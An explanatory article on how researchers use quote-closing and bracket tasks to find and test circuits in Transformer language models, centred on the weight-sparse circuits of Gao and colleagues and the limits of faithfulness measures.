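# Quote-closing and bracket-type tasks for studying circuits in Transformers

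## What the tasks are and why researchers use them

Quote closing and bracket type are two small prediction tasks for language models. In quote closing, the model reads the beginning of a string and must close it with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In bracket type, it must close a bracket with the matching kind, square or curly. Researchers use both tasks in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained neural network carries out. A one-line rule determines the correct answer, so researchers can focus on finding the parts of the network that produce it.

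A quote-closing prompt in Python looks like this:

`print("hello`

Here `")` is the right continuation and `')` is wrong. A bracket-type prompt might be

`{ a b c`

where `}` is right and `]` is wrong. Call the mark that the answer must match the opener. One rule then covers both tasks: find the opener and copy its type. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the quote version, a model can solve it by remembering which type of quote opened the string and reproducing that type at the end.

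### The parts of a Transformer that the tasks involve

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or bits of punctuation from a fixed vocabulary. Token boundaries matter for these tasks because a bare quotation mark can merge with its neighbours in various ways. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and used `("` and `('` as openers because each pair is always a single token in their vocabulary.

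The network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. A single coordinate of the stream is called a channel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is an early source for this description.

Each layer is either an MLP layer or an attention layer. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the channels there, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from the stream at each position. To update position i, the head scores every position j up to and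 including i by the product q_i · k_j (scaled by a constant), turns the scores into positive weights a_ij that add up to one, and writes the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, into the stream at i. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

A single attention head is enough for quote closing. In a hand-made example, the head has a key of 10 at any quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, a query of 1 everywhere, and a value of +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for anything else. On the prompt `" a b c`, the scores at the last position are 10, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax, the usual weighting function, gives the opening quote a weight of about 0.9999, so the head adds almost exactly +1 to the residual stream there. If the prompt starts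 with a single quote instead, the head adds almost exactly −1. The model can then choose the right closing quote if positive numbers raise the logit of the double quote and negative numbers raise the logit of the single quote.

Any working solution has to use at least one attention head. If two prompts differ only in the opening quote or bracket and more tokens follow it, the last token is the same in both, so MLP layers acting on that position alone would give the same result for both prompts. Only attention can bring information about the opener to the last position.

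### A task as a finite list of inputs

"The model closes quotes correctly" is too loose a claim to check. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, makes it exact with four ingredients. There is a finite set D of input sequences, the declared domain. There is a small set T of candidate tokens, which for quote closing are the two closing quotation marks. There is a reference program P, a symbolic rule that assigns the correct candidate to every input in D. And there is the projected decision. For a model or part of a model F, write F_t(x) for the logit that F gives to token t on input x. Then

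d_T(F, x) = the token t in T for which F_t(x) is largest.

F performs the task on D if d_T(F, x) = P(x) for every x in D.

By design, the projection excludes every token except the candidates. Suppose a model gives a newline a logit of 5.0, the double quote 3.4 and the single quote 2.1. The model would most probably print a newline, but its projected decision is the double quote because the newline is not a candidate. So a correct projected decision shows that the model ranks the two marks in the right order, but not whether it would have closed the string.

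The choice of D matters just as much, and an invented example shows how. Let every input consist of one opener, either `'` or `"`, followed by three filler tokens from the alphabet a, b, c, d. There are 2 × 4³ = 128 such inputs, among them `"abd` and `'aac`. (Each of Somani's two domains also has 128 sequences, but the example is not a description of how he built them.) Now compare two rules:

- Copy the type of the first token.
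- Find the opener, wherever it is, and copy its type.

In this domain, the first token is always a quotation mark and no other token is. The rules "find the opener" and "copy the first token" therefore select the same token and give the same answer on all 128 inputs, but they require different mechanisms. The hand-made head above follows "find the opener" because its key depends on what the token is. A head whose key is 10 at position one and 0 elsewhere, regardless of the tokens, would follow "copy the first token". Researchers cannot distinguish the two heads by their answers to inputs in this domain.

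Allowing the opening quote at any of the four positions widens the domain to 4 × 2 × 4³ = 512 inputs, which can distinguish "copy the first token" from "copy the quotation mark". The first token is a filler in 384 of these inputs, so "copy the first token" gives no valid answer there. If the rule defaults to a double quote in those cases, it is wrong on 192 of them. However, each of the 512 inputs contains only one quotation mark, so they cannot distinguish "copy the first quotation mark" from "copy the last quotation mark". That requires a prompt such as `"it's`, where the apostrophe after the opening quote is the same character as a single quote.

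Somani notes that a circuit in a quote-closing domain could track the first quote, track the last quote, follow the parity of a count, or rely on accidents of the particular inputs. The parity rule "Answer single if the number of single quotes is odd, otherwise double" is also right on all 128 inputs of the invented domain. Running every input shows what a model answers on D, but not how it reaches those answers or what it would do just outside D.

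### Why these tasks

These tasks appeal to researchers largely because nobody has to judge the output. P gives the correct answer, whereas a summary or a proof needs a grader. T has two members, so blind guessing on a balanced domain scores 50 percent. A small domain can also be tested exhaustively, and Somani points out that with 128 inputs, one can run them all. Exhaustive testing is impossible over free text, so Gao and colleagues, who use a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and prompts of up to 256 tokens, work from samples.

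The tasks also supply minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ by only one token. For example, changing `("` to `('` changes the correct closing quote from double to single. Any difference inside the network between the two runs therefore comes from that token. Researchers also use minimal pairs to study behavior unrelated to punctuation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, scores each candidate circuit separately on every minimal pair.

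Comparing only the two prompts in a minimal pair misses any part of the circuit that does the same thing in both. Gao and colleagues describe this problem for another of their tasks, in which the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name varies between pairs but not within a pair, so the comparison misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. In quote closing, it should likewise miss whatever detects that a string is open and about to end.

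Finally, a model that learns to predict Python code has a reason to learn quote closing, because Python accepts both kinds of quotation mark and requires each string to end with the kind that began it. This argument applies to the work of Gao and colleagues, who trained on Python code and then tested for quote closing as one of 20 hand-written tasks. Somani trained his smallest model, which has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, on the two tasks themselves, so the argument does not apply to it. He presents those experiments as a test of his verification machinery and draws no conclusions from them about natural language.

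### Three bracket tasks that are easy to confuse

"Bracket task" can mean at least three things in this literature, and they make quite different demands on a model.

| Task | Prompt | Right answer | What the model must keep track of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket type | `{ a b` | `}`, not `]` | the kind of a single opener |
| Bracket depth | `[[1, 2], [3, 4` | `]]`, not `]` | how many brackets are still open |
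| Nested matching | `{ [ a ]` | `}`, not `]` | the kind and order of all open brackets |

The bracket-type task has the same structure as quote closing but uses different symbols. The model sees one opening bracket of two possible kinds and has to remember one bit, which kind it was. In bracket-depth tasks, the model has to count open brackets and can ignore their kind. In Gao and colleagues' version, `bracket_counting`, the model has to end a flat list with one square bracket and a list of lists with two.

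Nested matching requires a model to track both the kind and the order of brackets, so simple copying rules fail. The correct closer is `]` after `{ [ a` and `}` after `{ [ a ]`, but "copy the first opener" gives `}` both times and "copy the last opener" gives `]` both times. The correct rule is to copy the most recent opener that is still open. To apply it at every point, a model needs the equivalent of a stack, a list to which it adds each new opener and from which it removes the latest one when that bracket closes. The memory this takes grows quickly, since ten open brackets of two kinds can appear in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different orders, while a depth counter only has to store the number ten. A result on bracket type is therefore not evidence that a model can handle nesting.

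The task set of Gao and colleagues includes `bracket_brace`, in which the model predicts whether the next token should be a colon or a comma, depending on whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list. Despite its name, it is not a bracket-type task.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts (nodes) and connections (edges) that is proposed to carry out a task. Researchers usually find one by pruning, which means removing parts of a trained model to look for a small remainder that still does the task. OpenAI describes two checks on the result. The circuit is sufficient if it still works after the rest of the model is removed, and it is necessary if the model fails once the circuit's connections are removed.

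Later layers need some number from every earlier part, so removing a part means replacing its output. Zero ablation, which Somani uses to delete edges, replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues use to delete nodes, replaces it with the part's average output, which they take over all the training data. The two methods can give different results. If a part outputs 5 on every input and a later layer works properly only when it receives that 5, zero ablation breaks the model, so the part looks essential. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5 and changes nothing, so the part looks unnecessary. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs the output to vary from one input to the next.

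Another common method, activation patching, takes the replacement values from a run on a different prompt, typically the other half of a minimal pair. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses it to compute a score. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The "clean" prompt is the original and the "corrupt" prompt is its altered partner. The method runs the model on the corrupt prompt, but overwrites the circuit's edges with their values from the clean run, and then computes

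faithfulness = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt).

For example, if m were 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupt prompt and 2.1 after patching, the score would be 5.1 / 6 = 0.85. The animacy work keeps the smallest circuit whose average score reaches 0.85. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to prune circuits, patches in the opposite direction. It runs the clean prompt and overwrites every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupt prompt.

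A score like this measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's output. The word "faithfulness" suggests that the circuit also shows what the full model computes, so it is better to reserve the word for that meaning and call the number a "faithfulness score". Somani makes a related distinction. If someone extracts a circuit so that its projected decisions match the full model's, one can ask whether it is faithful to the model. If the aim was only to match the reference program, he calls the result a task circuit.

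This distinction disappears on a task that the full model has mastered. If the model's projected decision equals P(x) on every input in D, a circuit that matches P also matches the model, whether or not it works in the same way. The two rules in the 128-input example show how much the circuit and model can still differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit and model may agree on a single input while computing very different functions. Testing more inputs rules out some of these functions, but not those that agree on every input tested.

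Faithfulness scores can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running automated discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task, then comparing equal-sized circuits from the same method on held-out prompts. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on those prompts. Within one group of these misranked pairs, choosing the circuit with the higher score based on zero replacement lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

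Circuit sizes are not comparable across studies because the studies define nodes and edges differently. Gao and colleagues count each neuron, each attention channel, and each read from or write to a residual channel as a node, and each non-zero weight as an edge. A single neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges. Their quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Somani's has 3 edges, but his graph links whole components (embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and logits). *MechRL* falls between the two in granularity, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes.

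Gao and colleagues use 2,048 residual channels and 16 channels per head in most of their experiments. In an ordinary dense model of that shape, where nearly all weights are non-zero, one head would read the residual stream through query, key and value matrices of 2,048 × 16 weights each, or 98,304 weights in total. A graph whose nodes are whole heads can represent all of these weights as a single incoming edge, so Somani's 3 edges do not make a simpler circuit than the 9 of Gao and colleagues. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models represent gender, calls even circuits of 10,000 edges "quite small" because they contain under 1 percent of the edges in its models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

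The edge count also depends on the method of removal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation, including the size of the parts, whether to remove nodes or edges, what value to replace them with, and whether to replace them at all token positions or only some. One earlier study in its comparison replaces the outputs of attention heads with averages at specific positions, while another replaces edges between heads and MLP layers with values from a corrupt prompt at every position. An edge count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an edge, what replaced the removed edges, and which inputs the circuit had to work on.

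## A string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse model of Python code

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a full diagram of a quote-closing circuit in a language model of Python code. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with each node as small as one neuron or channel. To obtain it, they trained the model so that most of its weights are zero, then pruned it for this task. The paper is also in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

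In a dense model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and tends to respond to unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network by packing many computations into the same neurons. Most earlier work tries to separate these computations after training, while Gao and colleagues try to train the larger, sparser network directly.

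### Training with mostly zero weights

The models are close to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The main change is that after every training step, the training code keeps a fixed fraction of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. This fraction is the same for every matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, the rule keeps the half with the largest magnitudes, and an update produces 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7. The matrix becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next update still applies to all four weights, because the optimiser computes gradients for the zeros as well. A zeroed weight can therefore become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes its magnitude larger than that of one of the two kept weights.

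The rule also covers biases and token embeddings. Training starts with a fully dense model and steadily reduces the number of non-zero weights over the first half of the run. A separate, milder constraint keeps only the largest quarter of the activation values at each node location.

A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few residual channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of Python code. Adding parameters while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. They tested this with between 0.9 and 14.8 million non-zero weights, and report that going beyond tens of millions without losing interpretability remains a challenge.

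Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and use than dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. The researchers do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. In his summary of the work, Gao says the longer-term aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

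The models were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base models. Of these, 10 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues hoped this simpler code would make circuits easier to observe at small scale, but they did not test how much it matters.

The other choice is to give the model a bigram table, a dense matrix that adjusts the logits using only the most recent token. With this table, the sparse weights do not need to store which tokens often follow which. The table cannot solve quote closing, because the last token is the same whichever mark opened the string.

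### Twenty tasks with two answers each

To measure how tangled a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python code. In each one, the model has to choose between two continuations. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Task | The two answers | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| `single_double_quote` | `")` or `')` | the quotation mark that opened the string |
| `set_or_string` | `.add` or `+=` | whether a variable holds a set or a string |
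| `for_while` | `in` or `:` | whether the loop is a for loop or a while loop |
| `enumerate_range` | `enumerate` or `range` | whether the loop has two variables or one |

`single_double_quote` is the quote-closing task. Its prompts come in minimal pairs, such as `print("hello` and `print('hello`. Each answer is a quotation mark followed by a closing parenthesis, as the table shows. Gao and colleagues chose these answers, like the openers `("` and `('`, because each is always a single token.

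This choice keeps the task simple but narrows it. Every string in the task starts right after an opening parenthesis, as in a function call. The task excludes lists of strings and assignments such as `x = "hello`. A circuit for this task needs to recognise only two opening tokens, and its success is not direct evidence about the other tokens that can open a string in Python.

### How the pruning works

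For each task, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well enough. The procedure has six steps.

1. Put an on/off switch at every node. There are switches where each layer reads from the residual stream and where it writes back, on every MLP neuron, and on every query, key and value channel. Turning a switch off mean-ablates the node.

2. Give each switch a learnable number τ between −1 and 1. The switch is on if τ is positive. The search begins from settings that put τ close to 0.1 everywhere, so the starting point is essentially the whole model.

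3. Adjust the values of τ to minimise

   task loss + c · k,

   where the task loss is the cross-entropy on the task, k is the number of nodes that are on, and c is the price of a node. With c = 0.0001, which is the starting value, removing 100 nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

4. Work around the fact that a switch has no useful gradient. A small change in τ usually leaves the switch where it is, so ordinary gradient descent would learn nothing. The algorithm keeps the hard switch when it runs the model, but uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when it computes gradients.

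5. After this optimisation, search for the value of k at which the circuit just reaches the target loss. The usual target is 0.15.

6. Recalibrate the circuit's output by fitting a scale and a shift to the final logits.

A loss of 0.15 means the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 0.86 on average (a geometric mean, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86). Guessing between two equally likely answers would give a loss of about 0.69.

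Recalibration can determine whether a circuit meets the target loss of 0.15. Suppose the right answer's logit is always 0.5 above the wrong one's. The circuit then ranks the two answers correctly every time, but gives the right one a probability of only 0.62, for a loss of 0.47. Multiplying the logits by 4 widens the gap to 2, which raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13. The circuit now meets the target, although nothing inside it has changed. A circuit that reaches 0.15 this way favors the right answer, but it need not be as confident as the full model. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether recalibration is principled in general.

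The switches are the same for every prompt and every token position, so a single circuit has to handle all the task's prompts, whether they use single or double quotes. Gao describes the circuits in his summary as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Some other methods produce a new graph for each prompt, and a researcher then has to work out what the graphs have in common.

Pruning is sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues tune them separately for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each. Early runs are generally poor and later ones much better. The reported circuit is therefore the smallest the search found, and a smaller one may exist. At every target loss, pruning with learned switches produced much smaller circuits than a simpler baseline that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss.

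### Sixteen times fewer edges than in a dense model

For their main quantitative result, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicts Python code about equally well. They pruned both models on each task, at a range of target losses, and averaged the circuit sizes across tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. In both models, a more accurate circuit needs more edges.

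The comparison counts edges, but the pruning algorithm penalises nodes. Every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. Suppose pruning leaves 20 residual channels and 20 neurons that could read from them. In a dense model, all 20 × 20 = 400 weights between them are edges. In a sparse model where each neuron reads only 4 channels, there are at most 80 edges. So part of the factor of 16 may come from fewer connections per node rather than fewer nodes.

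I would not call that a flaw in the measure, since

 a circuit with few connections is also easier to trace by hand. It does mean that the number describes wiring more than parts. The two models also match in predictive ability and not in cost, because the sparse one takes far more computation to train.

The quote-closing circuit is unusually small, with 9 edges. In the experiments that vary model size and sparsity, Gao and colleagues plot average circuit sizes on a scale that runs from about 500 to 4,000 edges.

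### Two strings traced through the circuit

The circuit comes from a model with 118 million parameters, including those set to zero. According to OpenAI's guide to the released code, *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, this is a somewhat older model whose training differed from the published method. In particular, OpenAI trained it at several levels of sparsity at the same time.

The computation has two stages, an MLP layer at the start of the model and one attention head much later. As OpenAI describes it, the embeddings first mark single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another. Two neurons in layer 0's MLP then turn these into two more useful signals:

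- The quote detector, in channel 985, is positive on both `("` and `('`.
- The quote type classifier, in channel 460, is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.

Two neurons are enough to build both the quote detector and the quote-type classifier. Suppose one responds to `("` and the other to `('`. The sum of their outputs is positive for either mark, so it serves as the detector. The first output minus the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it serves as the classifier.

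In layer 10, head 82 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to either kind of opener and copies its type to the end of the string. Training produced almost the same design as the hand-made attention head described earlier.

The following table uses invented numbers to trace `print("hello world` and `print('hello world`, which differ only in their second token. The query is 4, the key equals the detector, and the value equals the classifier.

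| Token | Detector (key) | Classifier (value) | Query × key | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| `("` in the first string | 2 | +1 | 8 | 0.999 |
| `('` in the second string | 2 | −1 | 8 | 0.999 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

For the first string, the head writes about +1 into channel 83 at the last position, which favours `")`. For the second it writes about −1, which favours `')`. Gao and colleagues label this final signal "How did this string begin?"

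The attention weights are identical for the two strings and only the sign of the copied value changes, so swapping the detector's value between the two runs would change nothing. Mean ablation does reveal the detector's role. If the detector were fixed at the same value everywhere, all four tokens would get a weight of 0.25, and the head would write only +0.25 or −0.25. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the signal would shrink to 0.005.

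The same description gives the node and edge counts. The MLP layer has two reads, two neurons and two writes. The attention layer has two reads, one write, and one channel each for the query, key and value, which brings the total to 12 nodes. If the neurons work by addition and subtraction as above, the MLP layer needs six edges, with one into each neuron and two out of each. The attention layer needs one edge into the key, one into the value, and one from the value to channel 83. The constant query needs none, so there are 9 edges in total.

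Suppose a prompt contains two strings, as in `print('a')` followed by `print("b`. Both openers activate the detector, and neither stage gives the later one more weight. With the invented numbers above, each opener would get about half of the attention, and their values of −1 and +1 would cancel. The full model would therefore need something beyond the mechanism described here to choose the correct closing quote. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who say they are confident of the mechanism on their task distribution.

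### Is the query really constant?

Treating the query as a constant simplifies the explanation, because the head then does the same thing at every token and needs no signal that the string is about to end. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full range of their training data. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). By comparison, "zeroing the O", which presumably means removing the head's output, raised it by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴.

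Both numbers are small partly because they are averages over all tokens, and few tokens in a Python file close a string. Their ratio is more informative. Fixing the query does about 18 percent as much damage as the larger intervention, so a constant query is a good approximation, but variation in the query still seems to help somewhat on ordinary code.

### What the researchers did by hand

The pruning algorithm tends to leave a few nodes that have almost no effect on the task. Gao and colleagues removed these manually, so the counts of 12 and 9 exclude them. The team also worked out what each remaining node represents and checked their descriptions with activation patching. This work took roughly one day of a researcher's time per circuit.

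The quote-closing circuit is one of three studied in this way, all chosen for their apparent simplicity. The other two, which handle bracket depth and the type of a variable, come from a different model with 475 million parameters. The quote-closing circuit is thus good evidence that weight-sparse training can produce a mechanism simple enough to draw in full, but weak evidence about how often that happens, even within the set of 20 tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the main results, presents evidence that the pruned circuit may not show what the full model does.

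Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to find such circuits without starting from a task, by picking a neuron and following its connections to work out what it does. To see how realistic this is, they counted the edges that join the circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) to the rest of the network. They found 41, of which the circuit uses 9. The same components would have 16,384 edges in a dense model with 2,048 residual channels. Because there are only 32 other edges to check in the sparse model, Gao and colleagues are optimistic about tracing this circuit without task data. They are less hopeful about the variable-type circuit, whose channels have 100 edges.

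*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far this optimism extends to the rest of such a model. The researchers sampled non-zero MLP weights from a sparse code model by Gao and colleagues and had a language model describe when each weight matters. For about 15 percent of the weights, a short description still held on new text, compared with 1.5 percent or less in two dense models.

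## A bracket-depth circuit and the inputs that break it

The head that closes strings finds an opener and copies its type to the end of the prompt. Copying a type cannot solve `bracket_counting`, the bracket-depth task in the same set. Here Gao and colleagues give the model the start of a Python list, and it has to choose between two endings:

- `values = [5, 3` takes `]`
- `values = [[5, 3` takes `]]`

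Both lists open with the same token, so the model has no bracket type to copy and instead needs the number of lists that are still open.

The quote-closing head could not supply that number even if it attended to brackets instead of quotation marks. Suppose it copies a value of 1 from every `[`. In the flat list, all its attention goes to one bracket and it writes 1. In the nested list, it splits its attention between two brackets and writes ½ + ½, which is also 1. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attends only to brackets writes the same value however many there are. Its output can grow with the number of brackets only if it also attends to other tokens.

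The answer tokens avoid an ambiguity in nested lists, where a single closing bracket can be correct if another row follows, as in `[[5, 3], [2, 4]]`. The tokeniser merges that bracket and the comma after it into one token, so a bare `]` is unlikely to be the right way to end such a row.

### From brackets to a yes-or-no answer

Gao and colleagues traced this circuit in a separate model, whose weights are public as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. The circuit marks the open brackets, averages the marks, and compares the average with a threshold. They are "reasonably confident" of this mechanism on their task distribution, but "confident" of the one for quote closing.

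The embedding of `[` writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711, which together identify the token as an open bracket.

Head 125 in layer 2 does the averaging. It sums the three channels into a single value channel that is active at every open bracket. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so all positions get almost the same score, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. After n tokens, each token has a weight of 1/n. If k of them are open brackets, with a value of 1 at each bracket and 0 elsewhere, the head writes

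k · (1/n) = k/n

into channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth".

In an invented example with 10-token prompts, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 then separates flat lists from nested ones.

Head 80 in layer 4 applies the threshold with the help of an attention sink. In ordinary attention, the weights on the tokens have to add up to one, even if none of the tokens is relevant. An attention sink is a learned number b that gives the head somewhere else to put its attention. If s_j is the score of token j, the weight on that token becomes

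a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^b + Σ_l e^(s_l)).

When b is far above all the scores, the sink absorbs nearly all the attention, and because the sink has no value to copy, the head writes almost nothing. Gao and colleagues use sinks in some models because they make attention circuits cleaner without much effect on the loss, but the quote-closing model has none.

Head 80 uses channel 1249 as its query, so its scores rise with the average. The resulting attention weight is nearly a yes-or-no answer. Suppose only one token competes with the sink, its score is 200 times the average, and b is 30. An average of 0.1 gives a score of 20 and an attention weight of about 0.00005, while an average of 0.2 gives a score of 40 and a weight of about 0.99995. The weight switches around an average of 0.15, where the token's score equals b.

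This works only if the sink is strong. If the score were only 20 times the average and b were 3, the two weights would be 0.27 and 0.73, so the head would respond gradually instead of switching on. With a strong sink, the head writes a clearly positive value into channel 1079 only for nested lists, and that value raises the logit of `]]`.

### Two ways to fool the average

The average depends on k, the number of open brackets anywhere in the prompt, and on n, the prompt's length. Either can change without changing the depth of the list at the end. The table continues the invented example, with the threshold still at 0.15.

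| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the model. To trigger the extra bracket, they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` on the line before the flat list `values =[5, 3, 11, 3, 12`. Python ignores comments, so the correct ending is `]`, but the model predicted `]]`.

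They produced the other error by lengthening nested lists, up to about 70 elements. The activation of channel 1249 shrank in proportion to 1/n, and on longer lists the model wrongly gave `]` the higher probability. They call this "context dilution". It also happens in the unpruned model, so pruning is not the cause.

If the average covers the whole context, the same dilution should occur for a short nested list near the end of a long file, because every earlier token adds to n. A fixed threshold can therefore work well only when prompts have roughly similar proportions of brackets to other tokens. This is one reason to apply the claim about the mechanism only to the task distribution, not to Python files in general.

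In the description, only `[` feeds the value channel, so a list that ended several lines earlier would still contribute to the average. Yet Gao and colleagues mention only unmatched brackets as distractors. They also report that a node in this circuit takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a singly nested list and inside a doubly nested list. An average over opening brackets would not return immediately to its "outside" value when a list ends. The full model may therefore subtract closing brackets somewhere that the simplified account omits.

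### The same error in dense models

Gao and colleagues found that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability, so the problem is not specific to weight-sparse training. They claim this only for long lists, not for the comment.

The shared error is consistent with the dense models averaging their brackets too, but models can miscount for other reasons. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested dense language models on closing parentheses in short pieces of Python, such as `print(str(5`. Every model scored 100 percent when the answer was one or two parentheses, but all the GPT-2 models scored 0 percent when it was four, even though prompts this short leave little room for dilution.

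*Failure by Interference* also explains errors quite differently. In its account, many attention heads and neurons promote answers of their own, some reliably and some not, and the model makes an error when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. The circuit of Gao and colleagues instead has a single mechanism, which fails when its signal becomes too weak.

Subtraction may also cause errors. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) used 168 prompts with 2 to 12 opening parentheses, some of them already closed. Among the prompts that needed three more closing parentheses, the model failed only on some with nine to eleven opening ones. The researchers conjecture that counting opening and closing parentheses and taking the difference gets harder as the numbers grow. A model that averages only opening brackets would not compute this difference.

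### What the four-edge drawing leaves out

The simplified bracket-depth circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, which fits the description above if the three bracket channels count as a single read. The layer 2 head then has three nodes (a read, a value and a write) joined by two edges. In the layer 4 head, a read feeds the query and a value feeds the write, which adds four nodes and two edges.

The bracket circuit is no simpler than the quote-closing circuit, although it has four edges rather than nine. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the components of the quote circuit. The simplified account also omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without task-specific data.

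Automatic descriptions of individual weights would probably not help much with the averaging step. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim generated such descriptions for a sparse code model, most referred only to the current token, and even the longer ones rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None described tracking a state across the prompt, such as being inside an open string. Such a description could identify `[`, but k/n depends on every token so far. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method would classify a weight that tracked this kind of state as uninterpretable, even if it had a clear explanation.

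The drawing is small partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. In two places, they removed a part that seemed to duplicate another part's work and rescaled the output that remained:

- Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, in a pattern very similar to layer 2's. One of its heads runs essentially the same circuit as layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result. They removed layer 3 and rescaled what layer 2 writes.
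- The final MLP layer uses channel 1079 to compute the logits. They removed this layer and rescaled what layer 4 writes to the channel.

The pruning algorithm only switches nodes on or off, so it cannot do this. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide superposition.

As an invented example, suppose two nodes carry x + y and x − y, where x is a signal for list depth and y is a signal for something unrelated. A later layer can add the nodes to get 2x or subtract them to get 2y. On the list task, y is always zero, so both nodes equal x and one looks redundant. Deleting x − y and doubling x + y still gives 2x on this task. On other code, where y is not zero, a layer that should get 2x now gets 2x + 2y, an error that testing on the list task can't detect.

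Gao and colleagues therefore tested the apparent duplicates on the full training distribution. Replacing layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss by 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, while zero-ablating it raised the loss by 4 × 10⁻³. For the final MLP layer, a linear replacement raised the loss by 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, and zero ablation raised it by 2.69 × 10⁻⁴.

The linear replacements thus avoid roughly 80 percent of the damage in both cases, which supports the view of Gao and colleagues that the redundancy is probably harmless. But they leave about a fifth of each part's effect on ordinary code unexplained, so "redundant" is only a good approximation here.

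### How much the failures prove

A low task loss is limited evidence for an explanation, because the pruning algorithm searches for circuits with low task loss. The circuit's wrong answers on long lists are more independent evidence, because the algorithm did not select for them and the unpruned model gives them too.

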